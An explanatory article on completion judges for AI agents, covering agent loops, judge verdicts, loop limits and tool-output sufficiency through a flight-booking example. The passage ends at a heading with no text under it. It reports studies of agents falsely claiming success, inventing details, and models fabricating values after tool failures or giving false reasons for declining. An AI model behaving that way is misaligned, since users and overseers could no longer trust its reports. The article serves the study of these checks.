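# Language models as judges of whether a tool's output completes an agent's task

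## What is a completion judge, and what does it decide?

A completion judge is a language model that decides whether an AI agent has finished its task, or has gathered enough information to finish it. An agent is a program that lets a language model use tools, such as a search engine, a database, an airline's booking service or a computer's command line. Each time a tool returns a result, the agent can either answer or keep working. Often the model doing the work makes this choice, but many developers give it to a second model or to a separate call of the same model. The judge reads the request and the record of the work, then returns a verdict, often just "yes" or "no".

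If the judge marks a task as complete too early, the user may be left with a half-finished task or an answer based on incomplete information. The agent does unnecessary work if the judge marks a finished task as incomplete.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents run in much the same way:

1. The user sends a request. The program around the model adds standing instructions and a list of the available tools, and passes the whole text to the model as a prompt.
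2. The model produces either a reply for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command" or "search flights for this date".
3. If the model produced a tool call, the program runs the tool and appends the result, the *tool output*, to the prompt.
4. The model reads the longer prompt and again produces a reply or a tool call. A single request can take hundreds of these rounds.
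5. When the model produces a reply with no tool call in it, the loop ends and the user gets the reply.

The full record of a run (request, reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and final reply) is its *trajectory*.

The loop ends when the model makes no tool call, and no step in it compares the result with the request. GitHub's *The agent loop*, part of the documentation for its Copilot agent, distinguishes two signals. One fires every time the loop ends and means only that the agent has stopped. The other fires only if the same model that did the work explicitly marks the task as complete. Ending the run or marking the task complete too early is an error called *premature completion*.

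Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, separates an agent's decision about what to do next from its decision about whether the work so far is enough to stop. In the plain loop, one model makes both decisions in a single output. A completion judge takes over the second decision.

### A flight with a checked bag

Suppose a traveller asks an agent for the cheapest direct flight on a given day, including the price of one checked bag. The agent queries a flight-search API (a service that answers requests from other programs) and gets back three direct flights, A at $89, B at $104 and C at $112, but no bag prices. Real flight listings can also omit bag prices. Google warns in its help page *What does the total price include?* that airlines may charge baggage fees on top of the prices it lists. Expedia Group provides baggage fees through a separate service, the *Flight Baggage Fee API*, which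 a program can query only with a token from the flight listing.

The judge should return no at this point. It could easily return yes, because the output is well formed, on topic, and contains a cheapest direct flight. The agent would then report flight A at $89. But suppose A charges $45 for a bag and B includes one in the fare. With a bag, A costs $134 and B costs $104, so the traveller gets the wrong flight and the wrong price.

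If the judge returns no, the agent looks up the fees for A and B, and the right verdict changes to yes. C's bag fee is still unknown, but C's fare alone is already higher than B's total. A judge that returns no because that fee is missing would cause a lookup that cannot change the answer.

### Three questions that look alike

**Can the available tools serve this request?** This is a question about the set of tools, and an agent can ask it before making any call. If no tool returns bag fees, more searching won't help. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested how well models answer it. They took tasks that agents had solved, found the tools that every successful run had used, removed those tools, and had nine models judge feasibility before starting. GPT-5.5 did best and still went ahead with 23.5% of the impossible tasks. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model,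 went ahead with 73.9%. (Cheng and colleagues call this share the "false continue rate". It is a different error from the *false continue* of a completion judge, where the task was already done.)

An agent can't always tell before calling a tool whether the output will complete its task. For example, Expedia's fee service can accept a request and return a success code with the warning "Fee Information is not available", which leaves the agent without the fee. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks in which one version contains a reason not to act. In 97 of the pairs, the reason appears only after the agent has started using its tools.

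**Does the output so far contain enough to answer?** The output is *sufficient* if the request can be answered from the gathered information without guessing. The three fares are not sufficient until the agent also has the fees for A and B.

**Has the task been done?** How much this question differs from sufficiency depends on the request. The *AgentAbstain* benchmark divides its tasks into informational ones, where the reply is what the user wanted, and operational ones, where something in the world has to change. The traveller's question is informational, so once the agent has the fees, it only has to reply correctly. If the traveller had asked the agent to book the flight, the same tool outputs would be enough to choose flight B, but the task would not be done until the agent had booked it.

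An agent's confident last message doesn't establish that the task is complete, either. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent ends its run with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. A *false success* is a claim of completion that the state of the environment contradicts. Accordingly, Liu and colleagues require an operational task to pass two checks, one of the tool-call log and one in which a model reads the reply. For their other kind of task, informational, they use only the model's reading of the reply.

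Confusing whether the tools could serve a request with whether the request was completed can invalidate a measurement. ToolLLM, an early project on agents with thousands of APIs, had GPT-4 first decide whether the APIs an agent had picked could serve the request, and counted every "non-solvable" as a pass. In *AnyTool*, Du, Wei and Zhang (2024) tested this procedure with randomly picked APIs. GPT-4 labelled nearly all the requests non-solvable, so the pass rate was 99.0% even though the requests were unanswered. Du and colleagues then scored only whether the solution resolved the request, using a set they had checked by hand for solvability. Their own agent makes one call to check whether the chosen tools could serve the request and another to review the finished solution.

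### Why use a second model at all?

Some requests don't need a model judge. If a user asks an agent to fix a failing test, a program can run the test. Where such a check exists, it tends to agree with human verdicts more often than a model does. *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate desktop software, compared both methods with human verdicts on 120 finished runs. Its programmatic checker matched the human verdict on 113 runs, while a model judge matched it on 95.

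The flight request has no ready-made test of this kind. Someone would have to write down which fields this request needs, then do it again for the next traveller, who wants a window seat and a refundable fare. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that automatic metrics are fast and reproducible but require a target that someone can formalize, while human judgment can handle open-ended work but is slow and costly. Anthropic's documentation for its agent software notes that a complex task can chain dozens of tool calls, so people can't plausibly read every step either. The main reason to use a language model is that it can read a free-form request and a free-form record quickly.

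Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* gives one reason to use a separate judge instead of the working model: a grader with its own context window (the text available to a model) "isn't influenced by the agent's reasoning". This is a vendor's rationale for a design, and it doesn't show that separate judges are accurate. A model's judgment is also only one way to end a run. *AgentProofBench* (2026), a benchmark of checkers for web agents, compares the agent's own decision to stop with a fixed number of extra rounds, a check by a program and a check by a model.

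### Judging during a run and after it

A judge can work while the agent is still running or score the record once the run is over. The prompt may be nearly the same in both cases, but what happens after the verdict is different.

Scoring a finished run doesn't change the result for its user. If the judge wrongly returns yes on the flight request, a benchmark credits the agent with a success it didn't have, but the traveller already had the wrong answer. If the judge checks the answer during the run, a wrong yes lets the agent give it to the traveller, while a no sends the agent back to work. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, lets a user set a condition that a small model checks after every turn.

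The same judge can be used both while an agent works and after it stops. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *NavHarness*, built an agent that searches houses for objects. When the agent asks to stop, a judge examines the evidence. If the judge reaches a definite verdict that contradicts the agent's claim, the agent has to resume its search, but this can happen only once per task. After the agent stops, the judge's assessment is recorded but does not affect the score. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a checker for finished records that can also run while the agent works. When it did, the same agent solved 11 of 12 public problems from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics questions, instead of 8. Twelve problems is a small sample, but a verdict given after the run could not have changed how many the agent solved.

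A rule that works well for one use may therefore work badly for the other. The judge in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), which reads finished logs, is instructed to prefer concrete evidence, such as a tool call, to the agent's own claims, and to answer "no" when it is unsure. In a scorer, that caution makes the reported success rate somewhat low. In a live loop, each unsure "no" triggers another round of tool calls, which may or may not find the missing bag fee.

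### The four outcomes and their rates

The work is either complete or not, and the judge returns either yes or no, so there are four possible outcomes, two of which are errors. In a *false stop*, the run ends because the judge returned yes when there was not enough information or the task was not done. In a *false continue*, work goes on because the judge returned no when the task was already done.

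The counts in the table come from an experiment by Liu on 36 synthetic tasks. Each task had one clean version with all the evidence in place and eight spoiled versions where, for example, a required part of the answer was missing or the evidence concerned the wrong entity. A model read the whole record of each of the 324 cases and judged whether the agent could stop.

| | Judge returns "yes" | Judge returns "no" |
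|---|---|---|
| **Complete** | Correct stop: the fees for A and B are in, and the agent's reply is flight B at $104. *18 cases* | False continue: the same reply, but the judge orders a lookup of C's bag fee. *18 cases* |
| **Incomplete** | False stop: only the fares are in, and the agent's reply is flight A at $89. *56 cases* | Correct continue: only the fares are in, and the agent goes on to look up the fees. *232 cases* |

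(Liu's model could also return "stuck", which counts as a "no" here.) A "positive" is a verdict of complete or enough, and four rates follow from the counts:

- The *true positive rate* is the share of complete cases that the judge calls complete: 18 of 36, or 50%.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of incomplete cases that the judge calls complete: 56 of 288, or 19%.
- *Precision* is the share of the judge's "complete" verdicts that are right: 18 of 74, or 24%.
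- The *base rate* is the share of cases that really are complete in the set: 36 of 324, or 11%.

The judge here was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an old model by late 2026, so the numbers illustrate the arithmetic better than they indicate what current judges can do.

A judge's precision is hard to interpret without the base rate, the share of cases that are actually complete. Here precision was only 24%, despite a false positive rate of 19%, in large part because Liu made eight spoiled cases for every clean one. Liu did this to test particular faults and did not try to match how often agents fail in practice. If the same judge, with the same error rates, were given 100 complete and 100 incomplete cases, it would call about 50 of the complete ones and 19 of the incomplete ones complete, for a precision of about 72%.

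A single rate can also make a poor judge look good. Liu also tested a critic from existing agent software, which in this test used fixed heuristics instead of calling a model. It passed all 36 clean cases, a perfect true positive rate, but also 252 of the 288 spoiled ones. A rule that always returns "no" would have a perfect false positive rate of zero but would never let an agent finish.

Liu then let the judges control live runs. The model that read the whole record stopped too early in 18 of the 66 runs that started from incomplete work, and ordered needless work in 21 of the 66 that started from complete work. A controller built around the shortcut critic never ordered needless work, but it stopped too early in 40 of the 66 runs that started from incomplete work.

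## How does the judge's verdict control an agent's run?

A completion judge returns text, which the program running the agent uses to decide whether to end the run, send the agent back to work, or give up. In the designs below, the program calls the judge when the agent has produced a reply and would otherwise stop, not after every tool output. After a "no", the agent may therefore make many tool calls before the judge reads the record again.

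### A "no" that restarts the search

AnyTool, the 2024 agent that Du and colleagues built, chooses among more than 16,000 APIs. A run goes like this:

1. Several search agents look through the catalogue in parallel and add promising APIs to a shared pool.
2. A search agent can call a function named `check_if_request_solvable`, which returns true or false. When it returns true, all the search agents stop. A full pool also ends the search.
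3. A solver calls APIs from the pool, at most 10 times, and either proposes a solution or gives up. If it gives up, it has to state a reason and name the APIs that were irrelevant or broken.
4. GPT-4 reviews any proposed solution. If it finds the request resolved, the run ends.
5. If GPT-4 finds the request unresolved, or the solver gave up, the program adds the stated reason to the search agents' histories and restarts them. Agents that had declared their own search finished stay off. The solver then tries again with a larger pool.

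Only GPT-4's review in step 4 acts as a completion judge, since `check_if_request_solvable` runs before the solver has called any API.

In one example, a user planning a charity event asked for a book about compassion towards animals and a random word symbolizing unity and empathy. The first answer included a book but no word, because of a query limit. The program then restarted some of the search agents, which found other APIs for random words, and the second answer included the word "transcendental", which fits the request only loosely.

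Removing the restarts cut AnyTool's pass rate from 58.9% to 19.6% on one set of requests and from 63.2% to 15.8% on another. These figures don't measure how accurate the reviews were, because GPT-4 also scored the final solutions, and a bad solution that got past its review had a good chance of counting as a pass. The restarts also used a lot of computation. An average request took 4.6 restarts and about 135,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

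### A condition checked after every turn

Claude Code's `/goal` command is a simpler and more recent design. The user writes a condition of up to 4,000 characters, such as "all tests in test/auth pass", which also serves as the agent's first instruction. The agent then works for a turn, which can include many tool calls and ends when it produces a reply without one. After the turn, as Anthropic describes it, the program sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model. That model returns a short reason and one of three verdicts:

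- **Not yet met.** The agent starts another turn, with the reason as guidance.
- **Met.** The program clears the goal and records it as achieved.
- **Impossible.** The program clears the goal and records it as failed.

The "impossible" verdict lets the judge end a hopeless run without calling it complete. A judge limited to yes and no would have to keep returning no.

The judge can't call tools, so it knows only what the conversation shows. If the agent repairs the tests but never runs them, the judge has no result to read. Anthropic therefore advises users to name both an end state and the check that would demonstrate it, for example that the command `npm test` exits without an error. (Claude Code also has an experimental kind of judge that can open files itself.)

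If a command is still running in the background when a turn ends, the program skips the judge's check. The judge then reads the record after a later turn, when nothing is pending. A run can end without a verdict. For instance, running out of credit clears the goal, while an overloaded server leads to three automatic retries and then a pause.

### A verdict that lists what is missing

OpenHands' *Goal Completion Loop*, a page in the documentation of an open-source toolkit for coding agents, describes a judge with a more structured verdict. The agent works until it calls a "finish" action. A second model then reads the transcript, without the agent's standing instructions, and fills in three fields:

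- `score`: the probability, from 0 to 1, that the whole objective is provably done
- `complete`: true or false
- `missing`: a short description of what remains, or nothing if the objective is complete

If `complete` is true, the program ends the run with the status "complete". If it is false, the program puts the text of `missing` into a new message, and the agent continues in the same conversation. If `complete` is still false after 10 rounds of judging (the default limit), the program ends the run with the status "capped".

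Claude Code's judge also gives a reason with every "not yet met". But OpenHands has no field for an impossible objective, so an agent that needs information that doesn't exist keeps trying until it reaches the cap.

The loop first appeared in VascoSch92's code contribution *feat(sdk): add /goal SDK core (judge-driven goal-completion loop)* (June 2026). In a trial run there, the agent had to write an addition function and a passing test. The judge accepted the work in the second round, and the agent and judge together cost about $0.19.

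In a version for servers, described in OpenHands' *Conversation Goals*, any ordinary message from the user interrupts the goal, and the user can resume it later. A capped goal can't be resumed.

### The flight request in this loop

Suppose the traveller's request goes through the OpenHands loop, with the objective "find the cheapest direct flight, including the price of one checked bag":

1. The agent queries the flight search, gets fares of $89, $104 and $112, and replies with flight A at $89.
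2. The judge finds no bag prices in the transcript. It sets `complete` to false and writes "bag fees for flights A and B" under `missing`.
3. The program sends this to the agent, which queries the fee service. Flight A charges $45 for a bag and flight B includes one. The agent replies with flight B at $104.
4. The judge sets `complete` to true, and the run ends after two rounds.

A wrong yes at step 2 would have been final, because the program doesn't call the judge again after a yes.

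Suppose the judge is too strict at step 4 and writes "bag fee for flight C" under `missing`. The agent already has the right answer, but it queries the fee service anyway, and the service has no fee for C. If the judge lists the fee as missing every time, the run continues for eight more rounds and ends as "capped", even though the correct answer has been in the transcript since round two. Claude Code's judge might instead call the condition impossible, in which case the program would record a failure.

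### Codex has goals but no separate judge

OpenAI's Codex has a `/goal` command too. In *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, Willison (2026) noted in April that the command seemed to work mainly through prompts the program inserts at the end of a turn. According to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, these prompts require the model to compare the objective with evidence, such as test results or changed files, before it marks the goal complete. If the goal is still open and nothing else is pending, the program can start another turn.

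This improves on the plain agent loop because a reply without a tool call no longer has to end the work. But the model that did the work still decides whether it is finished, so a wrong decision is premature completion, not a false stop. DeepSeek's open-source agent software, published in August 2026, works in a similar way. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's documentation describes completion as "worker self-declaration" and leaves an independent evaluator for later.

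Nous Research took the idea of persistent goals from Codex for its Hermes agent but added a judge. *Persistent Goals (/goal)* describes the judge as a separate model call that returns "done", "blocked", "continue" or "wait". A "wait" verdict pauses the loop, for example while a long build finishes.

### When the program can't read the verdict

The program needs a fallback rule because judges sometimes return prose instead of the expected fixed format, and sometimes the call fails and returns nothing.

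OpenHands treats an unreadable verdict as not complete, with a score of 0, and Nous Research treats it as "continue". Both rules stop a garbled reply from ending a run early, but they create extra work. In an automated test of the OpenHands code, the judge's first reply was "not json at all". The program sent the agent back to work with the feedback "Judge verdict could not be parsed", which identified nothing for the agent to fix. The second verdict was readable but negative, and the run ended as capped because the test allowed only two rounds.

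Calling the judge again on the same transcript seems better, since the agent's work isn't what failed. Bhardwaj and colleagues draw a related distinction, for checks in general, between rejecting the work and being unable to judge it, for example because the check's reference file is missing. In their design, a rejection sends the agent back to work, but a check that can't judge the work stops the run and reports an error, because more work by the agent can't repair the check.

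Anthropic's page on `/goal` doesn't specify what happens when the verdict is unreadable. Claude Code implements the command as a *hook*, a check that runs at a certain event, in this case when the agent is about to stop. For hooks that run a script, Anthropic explains that invalid output normally lets the event go ahead, so the agent would stop. The documentation doesn't specify whether a malformed reply from a model has the same effect, so a developer who relies on `/goal` would have to test it.

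| | After a yes | After a no | Unreadable verdict | What else can end the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyTool | Returns the solution | Adds the reason to the search agents' histories and restarts the search | No stated rule | 200,000 tokens, or a maximum number of restarts |
| Claude Code `/goal` | Clears the goal as achieved | Starts another turn with the reason as guidance | No stated rule | An "impossible" verdict, a stalled loop, or an error the user has to fix |
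| OpenHands goal loop | Ends as "complete" | Sends the `missing` text to the agent | Counts as not complete | 10 rounds of judging by default, or a message from the user |

### Turn caps and stalled loops

An agent that stops only when the judge returns a yes could run forever. The judge may be too strict, the information may not exist, or the program may be unable to read the judge's replies. Some software still leaves it to the developer to set a limit. Strands Agents, another toolkit, puts no limit on the number of attempts in its judge loop by default, according to its documentation.

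Bhardwaj and colleagues define a *bounded loop* as a worker, an independent check that the worker can't alter, and a budget fixed in advance. If the budget allows *m* attempts, the loop stops after at most *m*. The proof uses a counter that goes up by one with each attempt and never goes down, and the loop exits when the counter reaches *m*. The proof assumes that each attempt ends, so a tool call that might hang needs its own time limit.

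A second rule can stop the loop sooner, after *w* attempts in a row without progress. If the last progress came at attempt *j* (or *j* = 0 if there was none), the loop runs for at most

min(*m*, *w* + *j*)

attempts. With *m* = 10 and *w* = 3, an agent that makes progress only on its first two attempts stops after five. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this with a scripted worker that stalled after 0, 1, 2 or 4 productive attempts, and the loop stopped after 3, 4, 5 and 7 attempts, exactly as the formula predicts. They put the median agent turn at 48.3 seconds, so stopping after 3 attempts instead of 10 saves nearly six minutes. Because the worker was scripted, the experiment checks the loop's arithmetic and doesn't tell us how often real agents stall.

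How long a run continues depends largely on what counts as progress. After the judge has sent the agent back eight times in a row, Claude Code overrides the next "no" and ends the turn, but any tool call resets the count, according to Anthropic. Codex is stricter and suppresses the next automatic turn after a single automatic turn without a tool call. Both rules catch an agent that only argues that it has finished, but not the agent that keeps asking the fee service for flight C's bag fee, because each useless lookup would count as a tool call. Bhardwaj and colleagues tie progress to the evidence their check uses, so lookups that return nothing new should count as a stall.

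OpenHands and Hermes count rounds in ordinary program code, and Hermes pauses after 20 turns by default. In Claude Code, the user can write a limit into the condition itself, such as "or stop after 20 turns", and Anthropic says the judge decides from the conversation whether the agent has reached it. This seems a weak safeguard against a faulty judge, since the same judge has to detect the limit. It also makes a verdict of "met" ambiguous, because the agent can satisfy the condition just by reaching turn 20.

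### Spending limits and restarts

A cap on turns is a poor limit on cost, because one turn may contain a single lookup and another hundreds of tool calls. AnyTool therefore limits tokens, allowing 200,000 in total for the search agents, the solver and the restarts. When Codex reaches its budget, the model is supposed to stop substantive work, summarize what it has done and name the next useful step. A program that checks the budget only between attempts can still exceed it during a long one. Bhardwaj and colleagues also enforce the limit during each attempt, and reserve part of the budget for the agent to write a handover note.

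Restarts need a limit of their own. When AnyTool's reviewer rejects an answer, it reactivates search agents that had already stopped. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove a bound for systems like this, where a late failure can rerun earlier steps and give them their full number of attempts again. If step *i* may make *mᵢ* attempts and the whole run may restart *R* times, the total number of attempts is at most

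(*R* + 1) × (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *mₙ*).

If a search step allows 10 attempts and an answering step allows 5, and both can be restarted up to twice, the run could take 45 attempts in all. The proof holds only if *R* is a single count for the whole run that is never reset.

These limits do not ensure that the answer is right. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a loop of their own that halted on every run, as had been proved, but only after using up its attempts, because the agent's process was returning empty output. A program should therefore report a run that reached its limit separately from a completed one, as OpenHands does with its two statuses.

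The limits also don't help with false stops, since a wrong yes in round one ends the run before any cap applies. One remedy is to require a second, mechanical check. In Hermes, the user can add a command, such as a test suite, that must succeed before Hermes calls the judge. If the command fails, the agent gets its output and tries again. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that when a run needs a yes from both a program and a model, adding the model can't let through any incomplete work that the program alone would have stopped. It can only reject more work, including some complete work. The flight request has no ready-made command to check it, so its run ends on the judge's yes alone.

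## When does a tool result contain enough to answer the request?

The missing bag fees in the flight example are easy to spot, but it is often less clear whether a tool output is enough, so a judge needs a definition to apply. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a definition that studies in 2026 still build on. It studied systems that search a collection of documents and add what they find to a model's prompt. The added text is the *context*, and tool outputs play the same role for an agent.

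### The definition

A context *C* is sufficient for a question *Q* if and only if it supports a definite and plausible answer to *Q*. An answer is plausible if it could be an answer to that question, so a question about a birthplace needs a place. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory information isn't sufficient.

Joren and colleagues give examples of when context is enough to answer a question. "Bob's mother was born in New York" doesn't tell us where Bob was born unless the context adds that Bob's mother is Alice and that all Alice's children were born in New York. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't tell us which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. It is enough if the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

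A completion judge can apply the definition without knowing the correct answer. This is necessary because nobody has the correct answer during a live run.

To see whether a model could apply the definition, Joren and colleagues labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand. The set included difficult cases, where the context was closely related to the question but didn't answer it. They prompted the model to list the smaller questions it would need to settle, including hidden assumptions and any arithmetic, answer each one, and give a verdict of 1 or 0. With one worked example in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human label 93% of the time. Its precision and recall imply that it called about 4 of 53 insufficient contexts sufficient, a false positive rate of roughly 8%.

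That is an old model, and 115 cases is a small set. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) ran the same prompt on GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 model from OpenAI. They built pairs of very similar cases, only one of which had enough evidence, and measured how often the model rated that one higher, counting a tie as half. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.784, while guessing would score 0.5. Many of the lost points came from ties. The model gave both cases the same verdict in 26% to 57% of pairs, depending on the dataset. This score can't be compared directly with the 93%, but it suggests that near misses are still difficult for a recent model.

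### What models do without enough information

A separate check matters more because models don't reliably decline to answer when information is missing. In the cases that Joren and colleagues had labelled by hand as insufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a wrong answer 40% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37% and GPT-4o 15%. In most of the other cases, the models abstained. Adding documents also made models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, even though the documents often didn't contain the answer.

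Chen and colleagues found the same problem in 12 open models, which they had told to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions for which the evidence was insufficient. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so these figures don't show how the strongest current models behave.

### Relevance, correctness and prior knowledge

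**Relevance.** Chen and colleagues give the example question "When was the director of the film *Parasite* born?" One passage names the director, Bong Joon-ho, and another gives his birth year. A third passage, about an award the film won, is relevant but doesn't help answer the question. If it replaces the passage with the birth year, the context is still entirely about *Parasite* but no longer contains the answer.

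A judge that only checks whether the text is on topic can score well on an easy test. Using a standard set of reading questions, Chen and colleagues counted how many of each question's words appeared in the passage. This count separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993. When the unanswerable questions were about the same passage, the score fell to 0.573, close to guessing. Tool outputs resemble the second test, since a flight search nearly always returns something about flights.

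A sufficient context can contain a wrong answer. If the fee service mistakenly reports that flight A includes a free bag, the agent has enough information to answer "flight A, $89", but the traveller will pay more at the airport. The agent can also misread good information. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave wrong answers in 14% of the hand-labelled cases where the context was sufficient. A judge that has approved the information therefore still has to check the reply.

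A correct answer doesn't show that the context was sufficient. On three question sets, Joren and colleagues found that the leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Some questions had only two possible answers, so the models could guess, and in other cases they had probably learned the answer in training.

A judge that learned in training that flight B's airline includes a bag might return yes after seeing only the fares. It should return no, because under the definition the answer has to follow from the supplied text. The airline may have changed its policy, and nothing in the tool outputs would support the agent's reply.

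This rule can't exclude all outside knowledge. To conclude that Ali lives in France, the judge has to know that no train runs from Texas to Marseille. A workable version lets the judge use language, arithmetic and common sense to interpret the text, but not to supply the missing fact.

### Hard cases in tool outputs

**An error inside a successful response.** As with Expedia's missing fees, a success code doesn't guarantee a usable value. A fee service might also return:

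`{"status": "ok", "data": {"bag_fee": "[REDACTED]"}}`

The verdict should be no, because the field is there but the fee isn't. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, measured how a working model handles such outputs. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash 688 questions about fictional company systems, made it call a tool, and always returned something unusable. They counted a reply as dishonest if it stated a value that the output couldn't support, or if it declined but gave a false reason. The results depended heavily on whether the response admitted the failure:

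| What the tool returned | Marked as | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| A server error or a timeout | error | 0% |
| `[REDACTED]` in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| An unreadable value, such as `#Zx!!` | ok | 23.3% |
| An outdated or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| A response without the requested field | ok | 14.0% |
| No data, such as `null` | ok | 8.1% |
| A response that breaks off before the value | ok | 3.5% |

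Sethi and colleagues then had the model write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer, and the overall share of dishonest replies fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. The models they tested were answering questions rather than judging, but a judge reading the same output has to notice the same failure. It seems sensible to have the judge check explicitly for a usable value and ignore the "ok".

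**A missing field.** Suppose the listing for flight A reads:

`{"flight": "A", "fare": 89, "bag_fee": null}`

Here `null` means that the response has no value for the fee. It doesn't mean that the bag is free, so the verdict is again no. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, found a similar case in BiGG, a database of biological models. Its API returned `null` for the organism in one entry, although the organism appeared elsewhere on BiGG's website. They audited 15 scientific tools and confirmed 91 cases in which a call seemed to succeed but information was missing or misleading and nothing warned the agent. Missing data was the most common problem. (They tested for flaws that they already suspected, so the count doesn't show how often tools fail in normal use.)

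A tool result can also leave out whole records. Singh and colleagues describe an API that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and an agent that then reports them as "the records". If a flight search returns 3 of 40 flights in no particular order, there may be a cheaper flight among the 37 it left out.

**An empty list.** Suppose the search for direct flights returns:

`{"status": "ok", "flights": []}`

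If a search for direct flights returns no results, there may be no direct flights that day, which would be a complete answer. The agent may also have searched for the wrong date or used a filter that excluded everything. The output looks the same in both cases, so the judge has to read the tool call as well. If the call had the right airports and date and the service covers the relevant airlines, the judge can accept "none" as the answer. Otherwise it should request another search.

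**The wrong entity.** Suppose the traveller wants to fly to Portland, Oregon, and the search returns:

`{"destination": "PWM", "flight": "D", "fare": 76}`

PWM is the airport in Portland, Maine. Every field has a value, but all the values are for the wrong city. Search tools that return similar matches instead of exact ones make this error more likely. Singh and colleagues found that ChIP-Atlas, a database for gene research, could not distinguish a molecule from a chemically modified version of it and returned irrelevant results to the agent.

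**Stale data.** Suppose the request arrives on December 5 and the agent finds:

`{"flight": "B", "fare": 104, "updated": "2026-11-02"}`

A month-old fare isn't enough to tell a traveller what a flight costs now, though a page of the same age would be fine for finding the year an airline was founded. The judge therefore needs the date of the request, which Joren and colleagues include in their prompt. If the output has no date, the judge may have no way to tell that it is too old.

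**A request with several parts.** Suppose the traveller also asks whether the ticket is refundable, and the agent has found:

`{"flight": "B", "fare": 104, "bag_fee": 0}`

This output fully answers the original request but only part of the new one, so it is not sufficient. A judge is less likely to miss the unanswered part if it lists each part of the request and looks for support for each. It also has to read the outputs together, because the fare may come from one tool and the refund policy from another.

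The parts should come from the request, not from the fields the tools happen to offer.

### When the user asks for an action

If the traveller asks the agent to book flight B, the booking service might return:

`{"status": "success", "booking_id": "K7Q2"}`

When the user asks a question, the tool's output contains the information they wanted, but when they ask for a booking, the output is only the service's report that something happened, which may be wrong. The service might have accepted the request and then failed to issue the ticket. The agent might also have booked the wrong day, in which case the report of "success" is accurate but the task isn't done.

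One of the judge prompts in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) has the judge check whether the tool results indicate success and whether the agent's actions match the user's request. Both checks rely on the record of the run. To learn whether a reservation exists, for example, the agent has to look it up in a separate call, and even then the judge depends on that lookup being correct.

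A false continue can also do more harm with an action than with a lookup. If the judge wrongly decides that a booking hasn't gone through, the agent may book a second seat.

### The instructions set the standard

Two judges can read the same reply and disagree because their instructions define "complete" differently. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, wrote a deliberately lenient prompt for scoring agents. The judge receives only the request and the final answer, and returns "Solved" or "Unsolved" under these rules:

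- The answer must address every part of the request, but a genuine attempt at each part is enough.
- A refusal or an apology counts as unsolved.
- "Nothing" can be a valid answer, for example if the requested information doesn't exist.
- The judge should not use its own knowledge to check facts, unless the answer contains a severe error that conflicts with common knowledge.

The prompt also says, in capitals, "DO NOT BE TOO HARSH".

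Under these rules, "flight A, $89" is unsolved because it ignores the bag, while "flight B, $104 including a bag" is solved. "Flight A, $109 including a bag" is also solved, even if the agent invented a $20 bag fee, because $20 is a believable price and the judge can't see that the fee service returned $45.

This makes the prompt suitable for measuring whether answers cover the whole request, as Guo and colleagues intended, but it would be a poor way to decide when an agent may stop. Models can apply it consistently. On 77 samples, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with two human annotators 97% and 91% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (92%). Such high agreement shows that the judge follows the rules, but a judge following a lenient rule will still accept invented fees.

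### Asking before the first call

Before the agent calls any tool, some systems ask a model whether the request can be fulfilled. Yang, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Tool-augmented Large Language Models be Aware of Incomplete Conditions?*, using requests from APIBank and ToolBench. They made 1,610 requests impossible to fulfil, either by replacing the API the agent needed with a similar but unsuitable one or by deleting necessary details from the user's message. They then asked models whether an API call could fulfil the request.

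People gave the right verdict on 81% of a sample from APIBank, and the best models did somewhat better on the full set. ToolBench requests with deleted details were much harder. The published scores imply that GPT-4 answered yes for about 84% of these incomplete requests, and GPT-4o for about 38%. Yang and colleagues treat "no" as the positive verdict, so these rates are converted from their scores. Having GPT-4o mini go through the requirements step by step raised its accuracy on the incomplete requests from 58% to 76%, but lowered it from 78% to 70% on ToolBench requests with a replaced API.

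Another experiment by Yang and colleagues is closer to what a completion judge does. They took 100 requests with missing details and showed the models the result of an API call. In one version, the call failed because of the missing details. In the other, the agent had made up the details and the call succeeded, much as an agent might pick Friday for a traveller who gave no date. The models had to decide whether the user had provided enough information.

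After a failed call, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o each wrongly judged the result sufficient in only 4% of cases. After a successful call with invented details, GPT-3.5 Turbo judged it sufficient in 93% of cases and GPT-4o in 21%. These models are old, but the problem remains relevant. If the call used Friday as an invented travel date, the flight data may be accurate and complete for that day, and the judge can detect the error only by comparing the call with what the traveller wrote.

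### When the "insufficient" label is wrong

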